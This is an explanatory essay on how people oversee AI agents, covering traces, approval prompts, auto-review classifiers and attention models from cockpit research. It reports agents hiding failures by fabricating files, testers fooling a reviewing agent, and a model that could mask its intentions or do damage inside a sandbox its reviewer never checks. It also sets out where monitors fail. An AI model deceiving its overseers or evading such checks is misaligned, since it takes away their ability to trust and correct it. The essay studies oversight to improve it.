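# Where human overseers look, and how AI agents should show their work

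## What an overseer of an AI agent is shown, and how attention is measured

Human oversight of AI agents means having people watch, check and correct software that acts on their behalf. An AI agent is a language model with tools. A person gives it a goal in ordinary words, the model turns the goal into steps, and an action layer carries out the steps by opening web pages, running commands or changing files. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, that the user delegates discretion as well as labor, because the agent decides how to do the job and may change its approach halfway through. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the arrangement as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness, E is the environment in which the model acts, and U is the user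 or institution that delegates the task. The harness is the software around the model that holds its tools, memory, permissions and screens. It determines what a person sees of the work, so two products with the same model can give their users very different information.

An overseer is a person whose job includes noticing and correcting an agent's errors. Often this is the person using the agent. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and they can interrupt it at any point. Passi and Singh quote this line as an example of the common assumption that having a person in the loop amounts to oversight. Whether that person provides oversight depends on where they look and what they take in.

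### The parts of a trace

A trace is everything a system shows or stores about how an agent did a task. One small task illustrates its parts. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked employees of a large technology firm to have an agent find all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site and save them to a file in alphabetical order. The agent was Magentic-UI, a research system that can operate a browser, run code and write files.

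In a plan review, a person checks the steps an agent proposes before it acts. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that shows the user a plan, such as "open the site, find the appetizers, pick out those with tuna, write the file". The user can edit the plan, and the system later counts off the steps as the agent completes them. Commercial coding agents have plan reviews too. Anthropic's Claude Code lets the user approve the plan, approve it but still check each edit, or send the agent back to planning. xAI's coding agent keeps the plan review even for users who have switched on automatic approval of everything else.

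The reasoning trace is either the text in which the model works through the task or the summary of it that the user sees. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text, so a reader sees at most a summary written by a different model. On the company's current models, even that summary is hidden unless the developer requests it.

During the run, Magentic-UI shows a live view of the browser and stores screenshots at regular intervals. An action log beside the live view records the agent's commands, tool calls, files read or changed, and results. Each action gets a line of text, and the lines fold away under a summary of each plan step. A log entry only describes an action, and the description can be wrong. In a pizza order from the same experiment, a participant read and believed a log that listed three items as added to the cart, when the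 cart in the browser had two.

An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow one specific action before the agent takes it. Magentic-UI shows one before irreversible steps such as a payment, so the recipe search might finish without a prompt. Claude Code's Manual mode prompts before most file edits, commands and network access. However, its terminal and VS Code sessions now start by default in auto mode, where a second model "reviews actions instead of you", according to Anthropic.

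When the agent finishes, it leaves a changed file, here the list of recipes, and a summary it wrote. A coding agent's changed files may run to hundreds of lines, and programmers usually read the changes as a diff, a comparison of the old and new text.

Only one of ten attempts at the tuna task produced the list that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues intended. Five produced a wrong list, and in most of those the agent never scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although the section's header was visible on the page.

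Much of a trace stays hidden until somebody opens it. Claude Code collapses long tool results until the user clicks to expand them, and it shows the detailed transcript only when the user presses a key. A "focus view" that Anthropic (2026) added reduces the screen to the user's last prompt, one line on the tools used and the size of the changes, and the final response. These are all passive displays, which make information available on a screen without interrupting, like a dashboard or a status light. An interruptive alert stops the person's work until they answer it. An approval prompt comes close, since the agent waits for the reply. Claude Code also has a feature between passive displays and interruptive alerts, off by default, in which a side agent rereads the conversation and posts a short note about something the user may have missed.

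### How much there is to read

Passi and Singh illustrate the scale with a trivia question. Someone asked Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log came to 7,230 words. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed the run, adds that the answer was wrong; the correct cities are Braintree and Honolulu. A baseball question took 71 messages and 6,368 words, and that answer was wrong too. A person with a list of birthplaces and a map could check the first answer in a few minutes, but finding where the agents went wrong could take half an hour of reading at 240 words a minute. The developers whom Epperson and colleagues interviewed worked this way, saving the messages to one long text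 file and going through it afterward.

Everyday coding work is on the same scale. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user prompt led to an average of around 10 actions (sometimes more than 100) and 2,400 words of output. A typical session had about four prompts, or very roughly 9,600 words of output. Users whom Anthropic's classifier rated as experts got about 3,200 words per prompt, compared with 600 for novices, so the people best placed to catch a mistake also had the most text to check.

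An agent's records are hard to follow for reasons other than length. Passi and Singh note that they are scattered across plans, tool calls, memory and context, and that even with all of them, users often cannot tell why an agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint. Yet checking only the result can miss a faulty method. In the laboratory they studied, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its averages fell within the permitted tolerance. Only by going through the run did the researchers find that it had used data from one fly to represent the whole group, whose average happened to be close.

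### Four steps between an error and its correction

"Human oversight" runs together four things that can fail separately. The information that would reveal an error has to be available to the overseer. The overseer has to look at it, notice the error, and then act in time. For any one error, the chance that all four happen is a product:

P(corrected) = P(available) × P(looks | available) × P(notices | looks) × P(acts in time | notices)

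The bar means "given that", and each factor assumes all the steps before it.

As an invented example, suppose an agent makes 100 errors and 90 of them leave some sign in the trace. If the overseer looks at the relevant part 40% of the time, notices half of the signs there, and acts in time on 80% of what they notice, they will look at 36 signs, notice 18, and stop about 14 errors. A trace that contained a sign of every error would raise that to 16, while doubling the chance that the overseer looks at the relevant part would raise it to about 29.

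Changing one factor can also change another. If completing the record made it so long that overseers looked only 30% of the time, the result would drop to 12, worse than before the record was completed. The formula leaves out errors that are discovered in other ways, such as when a program crashes, and in real work nobody knows the four values. It is still useful for asking which factor a new feature is supposed to change. A fuller log can increase availability, but it would not have helped the pizza customer after they had read and believed the wrong count.

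Passi and Singh list four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over it, and timely intervention. A stop button helps only with the last. Knowledge mostly affects whether an overseer notices problems. Someone reviewing an analysis of flies, for example, has to know what a sound one looks like to spot a bad one. Passi and Singh think builders favor control and intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent did.

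### An older worry

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on industrial control rooms and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the same operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a written log did not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators would therefore need automatic alarms to detect problems, though Bainbridge warned that many flashing lights at once would confuse them. Control-room engineers now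 use the term "alarm flood" for more alarms in a short period than an operator can handle.

The paper reports no new experiment, and its half-hour limit applies to a display where little happens. An agent's trace is rarely like that, and many overseers read it after the run, so the limit applies more to the live view than to the log. Two of the paper's other arguments apply better to agents. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring a system that had worked acceptably for a long time. Bainbridge also argued that when a computer decides faster and uses more information than a person can, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Someone skimming an agent's final summary is in roughly the same position. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a follow-up three decades later, found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies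 remained.

Later research calls one of these habits automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. An overseer shows this bias by concluding that there was no error because no error message appeared.

Habituation is the decline in a person's response to a message as the message repeats. It doesn't require the person to trust the machine. An overseer tends to give the fiftieth approval prompt of the day less attention than the first simply because they have already seen forty-nine.

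### How researchers measure attention

Researchers measure attention by recording something that usually accompanies it, because no instrument records attention directly. The common measures capture different steps in the process.

Eye tracking is the most direct measure of where an overseer looks. An eye tracker estimates where on the screen a person's gaze falls. Researchers define areas of the screen beforehand, such as the plan, the log and the summary, and measure how often and how long the person looks at each. This can show whether someone looked at a status light at all, but it can't distinguish reading from staring. Bainbridge's operators, who copied numbers without taking them in, would have been counted as attentive.

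Records of what people open and click are easier to collect, and software can gather them during real work. If nobody unfolded a tool result, nobody read the hidden part there, but someone who did unfold it may have closed it without reading it. These records also can't show whether anyone read text that was visible without a click.

A short time on task can similarly show that an overseer didn't read everything, since no one reads 7,230 words in ninety seconds. A long time proves little, because the overseer could have spent ten minutes checking carefully, feeling confused or taking a phone call. Timings from products also change for reasons unrelated to attention. When the longest stretches of work that Claude Code did between user messages grew somewhat shorter in early 2026, Anthropic suggested this might be because the number of users had doubled and people had returned from holiday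 projects to more tightly defined work.

A person overrides an alert by dismissing it and continuing as before. A high override rate may reflect inattention, or good judgment if most of the alerts are wrong. Approval rates are ambiguous in the same way. If two of 100 approval prompts should be refused, an overseer who reads every prompt and decides correctly approves 98, while one who approves everything without reading approves 100. Their approval rates are nearly the same, and their decisions differ only on the two bad requests.

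Self-report means asking people how carefully they checked or how sure they are. It can reveal what they were looking for, which no log records. But people who miss an error don't know they missed it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) found that neither confidence nor gaze was a reliable sign that programmers had caught a planted defect.

Researchers can also plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in an agent's work and measure the detection rate, which is the share of errors, seeded or real, that overseers catch. Of the usual measures, only this one tests whether overseers notice mistakes. Small samples give imprecise estimates. For example, an overseer who catches 10 of 20 seeded errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%, at 95% confidence. The test must also include sound work, because an overseer who rejects everything has a perfect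 detection rate. It covers only the kinds of mistakes that researchers thought to plant.

Seeding can also change the behavior it measures. Bainbridge called it a mistake to keep operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting the system. In a 1980 study Bainbridge cites, people did worse with a computer aid than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

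## Four views on how an agent's work should be shown

People who build and study AI agents disagree about what to show an overseer. Some would keep the complete record of each run and show it to the user. Others would have the agent ask a person before every consequential action. Passi and Singh want a few chosen cues that the overseer can act on. Makers of coding agents increasingly want software to check routine actions so people can concentrate on plans, exceptions and high-stakes decisions. Each view depends on a different assumption about how people use their attention.

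### Keep and show the complete record

Some errors leave no sign in the final answer. Passi and Singh's fieldwork includes an example from a laboratory that was testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks in ways that scientists would accept. Tracking software had already estimated each fruit fly's speed in every frame of a video. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed with a small light on and with it off, then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group.

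Instead, the agent picked one fly with a lot of labeled data and in effect copied that fly's numbers for the rest. The fly happened to be typical, so the team at first believed the agent had succeeded. Ryo (a pseudonym), the project's lead researcher, later called the work "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Checking the answer was not enough. Suppose five flies move at 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 millimeters per second. Their average speed is 12, and so is the speed of the middle fly. Someone who checks only the answer can't tell whether the agent averaged all five flies or used just the middle one. If the agent picks the fastest fly next time, its answer will be a third too high. Using one fly also hides how much the flies differ, which a biologist needs to know to judge whether the light had any effect.

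Another argument for a full record is that an agent's account of its own work can be false. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. They suggest that auditors compare an agent's summary with the raw action log, which requires keeping the log.

This view has official and commercial support. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), reporting on an international meeting in Singapore, include auditability, which they define as being able to reconstruct what an agent did, among ten principles for managing agents. They also describe a pledge by a coalition of major Chinese developers to show users the full execution chain, meaning every step the agent took.

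A stored record can be useful even if only one person reads it, perhaps an investigator who already knows that something went wrong. Showing the record to every user helps only if they read it without being told of a problem and recognize the line that matters. The fly researchers went through the run because evaluating agents was their job, but an office worker who gets a plausible average from an agent has much less reason to do so.

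Passi and Singh think such records are necessary but warn against asking a model to explain its own steps, because the explanation can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

### Ask a person before each consequential action

The case for approval prompts is that they let the overseer stop a mistake before it happens, whereas a log can show that an agent emailed the wrong person only after the email is sent. The overseer doesn't have to watch the agent between prompts, and the organization gets a record of who allowed what. The user may also know things the agent doesn't, such as whether "cancel my trip" was meant to include the return flight.

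Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority takes this approach in its guidance on agents. As Bengio and colleagues report, it asks organizations to require human approval at significant checkpoints and lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior, and limits the user has set. OpenAI takes a similar approach with Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets a person approve, edit, or reject individual tool calls.

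All of this assumes that interrupting people makes them read the request, and that they know enough about the task to judge it, but a prompt guarantees only that they reply.

Someone also has to decide in advance which actions are consequential. Tech Policy Press' *When AI agents fail people ask the wrong question about why* objects that Singapore's guidance largely depends on identifying the risky actions before harm accumulates. OpenAI raised a related difficulty in comments quoted by Bengio and colleagues, telling a US standards agency that incidents can result "from the specific order and combination of tool calls". For instance, an agent with permission to read customer records and post on a public forum could leak the records by doing one after the other.

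The fly analysis would probably have gone through without a prompt. The agent read data, calculated averages and wrote a file, none of which is irreversible or high-stakes. The "unusual behavior" trigger might have caught it, but only if someone had already specified what a normal analysis looks like.

### Show selected cues that a person can act on

Passi and Singh complain that many agent screens are designed around what the system can easily display instead of what a person needs to notice. A scrolling log of tool calls is easy to build, but it does little to help a user see that a tool returned a false result and the agent kept it. Passi, in *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* (2025), had already argued that effective oversight of agents is currently infeasible, partly because their work is difficult to observe. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary of that critique, developers have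 built systems "to surface their own processing on their own terms".

Passi and Singh instead propose "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency. The screen should emphasize the few cues that let someone recognize a failure in time to do something about it. The right cues depend on the task and the person. An expert doing high-stakes work may need detailed action logs, whereas a novice may do better with automated alerts and a simple summary. Passi and Singh would also let users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it.

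Their best example is another task from the fly laboratory. An agent had to label each moment of a leg's movement as "stance" (on the ground) or "swing" (in the air). To do this, it had to convert leg positions into speeds, smooth out the noise, and count the leg as planted when its speed was below a threshold. The labels made sense only while the fly was walking, because a grooming fly moves its legs for other reasons.

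Before looking at any labels, Ryo checked a plot showing the movement of the two front legs over a couple of seconds. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines move together, something has gone wrong at an earlier step, and Ryo can find out before the agent builds on it. Checking the plot takes far less effort than reading the code.

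In the same task, even a good cue can miss an error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent passes data between the two without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one frame. The code still runs, the legs alternate, and the plot looks plausible.

Ryo's plot came from a scientist who knew how flies walk and which mistakes to expect; no product supplied it, either. This approach assumes that someone can choose the right cue beforehand and that people will notice it if they see it. In hindsight, the number of flies behind each average would clearly have been a useful cue in the averaging task, but the team had no particular reason to ask for it before the agent made the mistake.

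### Let software check routine actions

The makers of coding agents argue that frequent approval prompts can make users less safe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some frustrated users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, gave it full access to their computers. Others wrote broad exceptions, such as a rule allowing any command that begins with "python", which removes most of the protection because a Python program can do almost anything. Others approved commands they didn't understand. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls users' loss of attention to the prompts "approval fatigue".

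Prompts also make long tasks impractical. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the company's alternative, called asking before every command a safe default but noted that "you can't kick off a large task and walk away".

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When it needs to go beyond those limits, a second agent considers the request, the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effects, and approves or refuses. Trębacz and colleagues keep the two roles separate because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat a refusal as an obstacle. OpenAI describes the arrangement as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the limits stay the same. In one illustrative snapshot of the company's internal use, only three of 10,000 actions reached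 a person.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model is a classifier that sorts actions into safe and risky. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

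The assumption is that attention is limited and that people will consider each request more carefully if they receive fewer. Anthropic points out that users reject plans much more often than individual commands. This fits the assumption but doesn't prove it. People may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, while most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

Automated checks also compete for people's attention. OpenAI says, in describing its automated code reviewer, that people bypass a slow or noisy safeguard. The company therefore accepted missing somewhat more real problems in exchange for fewer false alarms.

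Both companies sell agents, so they have a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, but they are open about some of the limits. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewing agent into approving commands it should have sent to the user. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer never checks.

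The fly analysis would also have passed these checks, because they look for dangerous actions and the agent's mistake was a bad method. Catching it automatically would take a different test, such as a program that changes one fly's data at a time and checks whether the average moves. If changing the data for most of the flies had no effect, the agent had ignored them.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

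Mitchell and colleagues raise a problem for all four views. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that current agents gradually weaken the abilities their overseers need. Passi is an author of both this paper and the fieldwork primer, so the two sources are not independent.

They describe two kinds of decline. During a long session, people tire of approving prompts and stop reading closely. Over a longer period, they get less practice at the work and become worse at judging whether an agent has done it well. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly argues that people keep the competence to oversee a system by practicing the work it has taken over.

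Experienced people take shortcuts too. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu in which developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Relying on the plan is a particular problem for anyone who wants to replace routine approvals with plan review, because an agent can depart from a plan after the user approves it.

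The evidence for long-term decline comes mostly from other kinds of work. It includes an observational study of endoscopists who had used AI in colonoscopies, and brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model, which Mitchell and colleagues call initial evidence. Neither shows how quickly an overseer of agents loses skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could make itself worse. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of their work. A tired overseer may approve an explanation because it reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favor explanations that are confident and easy to skim, and the next overseer will have less reason to check. They present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it in a deployed agent. If it occurs, it could affect short displays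 too, unless someone other than the agent decides what goes on them.

Their proposed remedies fall into six groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own judgment before seeing the agent's, or say what evidence would change their minds |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the related changes together; software checks whatever needs no human judgment |
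| Behavioral monitoring | The employer tracks whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and plants known errors |
| Training and exercises | People regularly do the task without AI, and learn to recognize when their attention is slipping |
| Workload and scheduling | Overseers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs in shifts |
| Role design | Overseers have the right expertise, don't benefit from approving the work, and have no targets that reward speed |

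Many of these fit within the other views. For example, Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks and approval before consequential steps. They mostly add measures outside the display, such as breaks, rotation and seeded errors. Breaks let a tired overseer rest, which no display can do. Breaks, rotation and seeded errors also don't depend on the overseer's judgment at that moment, so they can still help after someone has stopped concentrating.

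The remedies have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to rate staff. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Some of the remedies come from research into other kinds of automation and others are new proposals, and Mitchell and colleagues have not tested them together on people overseeing agents.

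An obvious reply is that people delegate work because they don't want to do it themselves. Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. Trębacz and colleagues say that a team of expert agents can't stop every few minutes to ask permission for a trivial web request.

This is a strong argument against asking about everything, but Mitchell and colleagues want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need human judgment. The harder disagreement is over the time it takes to keep people capable of making those decisions, because the agent could have saved the hours they spend practicing without AI. Whether this practice is worthwhile depends on how fast skills fade and how often the overseer's skill prevents a serious mistake.

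Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorize in the middle of a running plan.

### Where the views part

An organization can combine all four approaches. Bengio and colleagues treat approvals, live monitoring, grouped review and AI-assisted checks as complementary, with the choice depending on the length and stakes of the task. The Chinese developers' pledge combines showing the full execution chain with active warnings about critical operations. Claude Code has a plan review, a classifier and a log.

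But combining these views still requires dividing up the overseer's time. Suppose someone has 30 minutes a day to check an agent's work. Answering 120 approval prompts at ten seconds each takes 20 minutes. The remaining ten are enough to read about 2,400 words, roughly what Claude Code produces in response to one average user prompt. How to divide the time depends on five things that people who hold these views disagree about.

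One question is whether people look at information that is available to them. Showing users the full record can improve oversight during a task only if they open it. If they rarely do, the record is still valuable to investigators, but someone or something else has to catch any error first.

Approval prompts are meant to solve this by making the agent wait, so their value depends on whether interruptions hold people's attention. The makers of coding agents say that this attention fades. If it fades because nearly all the prompts are trivial, a few well-chosen ones might work. But people may stop reading anything that interrupts them often, in which case even good prompts will lose their effect when they become frequent.

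It is also unclear how often people notice an error when they look in the right place. Ryo could interpret two lines on a plot because of years spent around flies, but someone without that knowledge could learn nothing from the same plot. If people often miss errors even when they look in the right place, more visible logs and more forceful alerts won't help much. Overseers would need more expertise, or cues that make the error itself stand out.

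Another question is how much detail to show. The fly analysis shows what a short summary can leave out, while Passi and Singh worry that raw information will overwhelm users. Bengio and colleagues describe a compromise called the Minimal Explanation Packet, which combines a summary of the plan with the inputs and outputs of each tool and indicators of whether the agent followed its rules. The useful test of any of these approaches is whether it helps people catch more errors, since a detailed display could make them feel better informed without helping them find any.

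Finally, the views differ on when to involve the overseer. At the planning stage, the agent hasn't done any damage, but there is no work to inspect yet. During the run, the overseer can still stop a small mistake from growing, but has to work out what the agent is doing while it is still working. At the end, the overseer has the most evidence, but a payment may already have gone through.

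## Do people look at displays that are merely available?

An on-screen sign of an error helps only if the overseer looks at it. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tried to predict where people look when they have several things to watch, mostly to help pilots. Their models imply that overseers will leave an agent's action log mostly unread. Studies of cockpits, web browsers and hospital dashboards largely support this, though people did look at some of the dashboards.

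### How often an instrument needs a look

In 1964 the psychologist John Senders argued that people check an instrument about as often as its reading changes. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966), a study for NASA, reprints the derivation.

Suppose a needle swings back and forth once every ten seconds. Someone who looks every ten seconds always finds it in the same place and may conclude that it isn't moving. Looking every five seconds is the least that can reveal the swing. In general, if w is the highest frequency in the needle's movement, in cycles per second, the observer has to look at least

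F = 2w

times per second. Engineers call w the bandwidth, and the rule comes from the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem.

Each look also takes time, and Senders assumed that it takes longer when there is more to read off:

D = K log₂(A/E) + C

Here A is the typical size of the needle's swings, E is the error the observer can tolerate, K is the time needed per bit of information, and C is the time needed to move the eyes and make the shortest possible glance. The instrument takes up a share F × D of the observer's time.

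Suppose an observer watches two dials, one with a bandwidth of 0.48 cycles per second and the other with 0.03. The observer must look at the fast dial 0.96 times per second and at the slow one 0.06 times per second, or about once every 17 seconds. If the swings are eight times the tolerable error, the observer must take in three bits per look. With invented values of 0.1 seconds for K and 0.2 for C, each look lasts half a second, so the fast dial takes up 48% of the observer's time and the slow one 3%. Two more fast dials would bring the total to 147%, so the observer couldn't look at every dial often enough and would miss things.

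Senders tested the theory on five students, who watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a needle crossed a threshold. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that the number of looks rose with bandwidth in almost a straight line. In later experiments with six dials, it still rose in a straight line, but much less steeply. By the fitted formula, people looked at a 0.48-cycle dial about half as often as the theory requires and at a 0.03-cycle dial more than three times as often. Senders suspected that people looked at the slow dials so often because they kept forgetting where the needles were.

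Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker and got nearly the same line. They also counted how many threshold crossings the students caught by pressing a key within half a second. The students caught 31% on the slowest dial and at least 47% on each of the others. They looked at the slowest dial more than the theory required but still missed most of its crossings, because they were seldom looking at the right moment. A log is easier to monitor in this respect, since a line about a deleted file is still there an hour later.

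### Checking for trouble

An agent's log grows by a line every few seconds. Taken literally, Senders's rule would have people looking at it all the time.

But the rule describes someone who wants to know the exact reading at every moment. As Senders and colleagues acknowledge, most operators only want to know whether a reading has gone outside its limits. The first experiment fitted the simple rule because all the dials had equally large swings and equally wide limits, so the faster dials also crossed their limits more often. For someone checking for trouble, what matters is the chance that something has gone wrong since the last look, weighed against the cost of looking. In symbols, looking is worthwhile when

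p > (cost of looking) / (cost of missing a problem)

where p is the chance that there is a problem to find.

An overseer deciding whether to read a log is in this position. A log as long as the one in the presidents example takes about 30 minutes to read. Suppose that one run in 50 contains an error that is visible in the log, and that a missed error takes five hours to repair. The threshold is 30 minutes divided by 300, or 10%, but the chance of an error is only 2%, so skipping the log is better. If the repair would take 40 hours, the threshold falls to 1.25% and the log is worth reading. Both thresholds are for a reader who always spots the error. If the reader spots only half of such errors, the second threshold doubles to 2.5%, and skipping is better again.

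These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who leaves a log unread need not be lazy or careless. They also illustrate the problem with letting each user decide whether to read it, because the user spends the time reading, while a missed error may harm a customer or a colleague who later builds on the work.

### Four things that draw the eye

Christopher Wickens and others built bandwidth into a broader model called SEEV, which stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, who added the model to a NASA simulation program, write it as

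P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(AOI) is the chance that a person looks at an "area of interest", such as one panel of a screen. The capital letters stand for properties of the display, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property affects where the person looks.

Salience (S) is how much something stands out. In Gore and colleagues' version, salience belongs to events, so a cockpit display is salient only while it shows an alert. Flashing gets the highest rating.

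Effort (EF) is the work of getting to the information, and it is the only term with a minus sign. The program calculates it from how far the eyes have to turn.

Expectancy (EX) is how often a person expects new information in a given place, and it is usually approximated by bandwidth. Gore and colleagues give the example of an altimeter during a controlled descent, where the reading changes constantly but at a steady rate, so the pilot expects no surprises and expectancy is low. Expectancy is similarly low for a log that reports one routine file read after another.

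A display's value (V) is the sum, over all the person's tasks, of each task's importance times the display's relevance to it. In one of their examples, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and keeping speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The navigation display's value is 0.08.

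Experiments with dials support the effort and salience terms. When Eisma and colleagues put the fast dials in the middle of the screen, people's looks followed bandwidth more than twice as closely as when the fast dials were in the corners. All six dials were on one ordinary monitor, so the extra effort was only a slightly longer eye movement. A click probably counts as effort too. In small experiments by Fleetwood, described in the same paper, people changed how long they looked at each dial when a new one took time to appear.

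In *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023), 33 students watched the same kind of dials. In half the trials, they could see only the dial they were looking at, and the rest of the screen went gray. In those trials, how often they looked at a dial hardly depended on its bandwidth, and they caught 31% of the threshold crossings instead of 47%. Much of the looking that had seemed to come from learned expectation was a response to movement in peripheral vision. The students had only minutes of practice, so experienced operators may depend less on such movement. But a folded log shows no movement, so even an experienced overseer gets no such cue to look at it.

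### An agent workspace with four panels

*Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces* (Steelman, McCarley and colleagues, 2017) describes how designers use SEEV to compare screen layouts before building them. We can do roughly the same for an agent. Its workspace might have a results panel where the agent's messages appear, a live view of its browser, a plan with the finished steps ticked off, and an action log that stays hidden until someone clicks to open it.

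Every number in this example is invented. The user has two tasks, getting the result (importance 0.8) and catching the agent's errors (0.2). The log is fully relevant to catching errors and irrelevant to getting the result, so its value is 0.2. The results panel is fully relevant to getting the result and half relevant to catching errors, so its value is 0.9. The live view and the plan are half relevant to both. All four weights are 1, and each panel's share is its score divided by the total.

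| Panel | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score | Share of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 46% |
| Live view | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 38% |
| Plan | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 15% |
| Action log | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2% |

If all looks were equally long, the log would get about 38 seconds of a 30-minute run. That is enough for 150 words.

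The shares depend on the numbers chosen, so the example is mainly useful for seeing what would change them. Unfolding the log, which lowers effort to 0.1, raises the log's share to 6%. Swapping the importance of the two tasks, as if the person's main job were to catch errors, raises it to 14%. Making the log panel flash when an abnormal entry appears (a salience of 1) raises it to 19%, but this requires software that can tell which entries are abnormal. The log comes last in the table because it does badly on all four terms: nothing in it moves, it is a click away, its entries are nearly always routine, and it doesn't help the user get the job done.

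A longer log makes this worse, which the SEEV formula doesn't capture because it represents the whole log as one place. If one line in 500 is abnormal and 25 lines fit on a screen, the reader must go through an average of 20 screens for each abnormal line. After the first few routine screens, the reader has good reason to expect nothing abnormal on the next.

### Pilots and the mode display

Airline cockpits are a hard test of whether trained people look at what is in front of them. A modern autopilot has many modes, and short text labels called flight mode annunciators show which one is controlling the plane's speed, direction and altitude. Sometimes the autopilot changes mode by itself, and a pilot who doesn't notice may expect the plane to level off when it will keep descending.

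In a 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, an eye tracker recorded where twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots looked during a one-hour scenario in a full simulator, which included several difficult events involving the automation. The labels showing the automation's mode were in plain view, and monitoring them was part of the pilots' job, but the pilots looked at them far less than at basic flight information such as speed and altitude. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was on, and often missed changes the system made by itself.

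Sometimes they looked at a label and still didn't understand what it meant for the flight. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the study for this point, and adds that an operator can also be aware of something without looking directly at it.

SEEV predicts pilots' attention fairly well. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues compared its predictions with how pilots divided their gaze in an automated 747 cockpit and found a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. In a simpler simulator study, an extended version also predicted how quickly and how often pilots noticed changes in the mode labels, with correlations above 0.95 across conditions.

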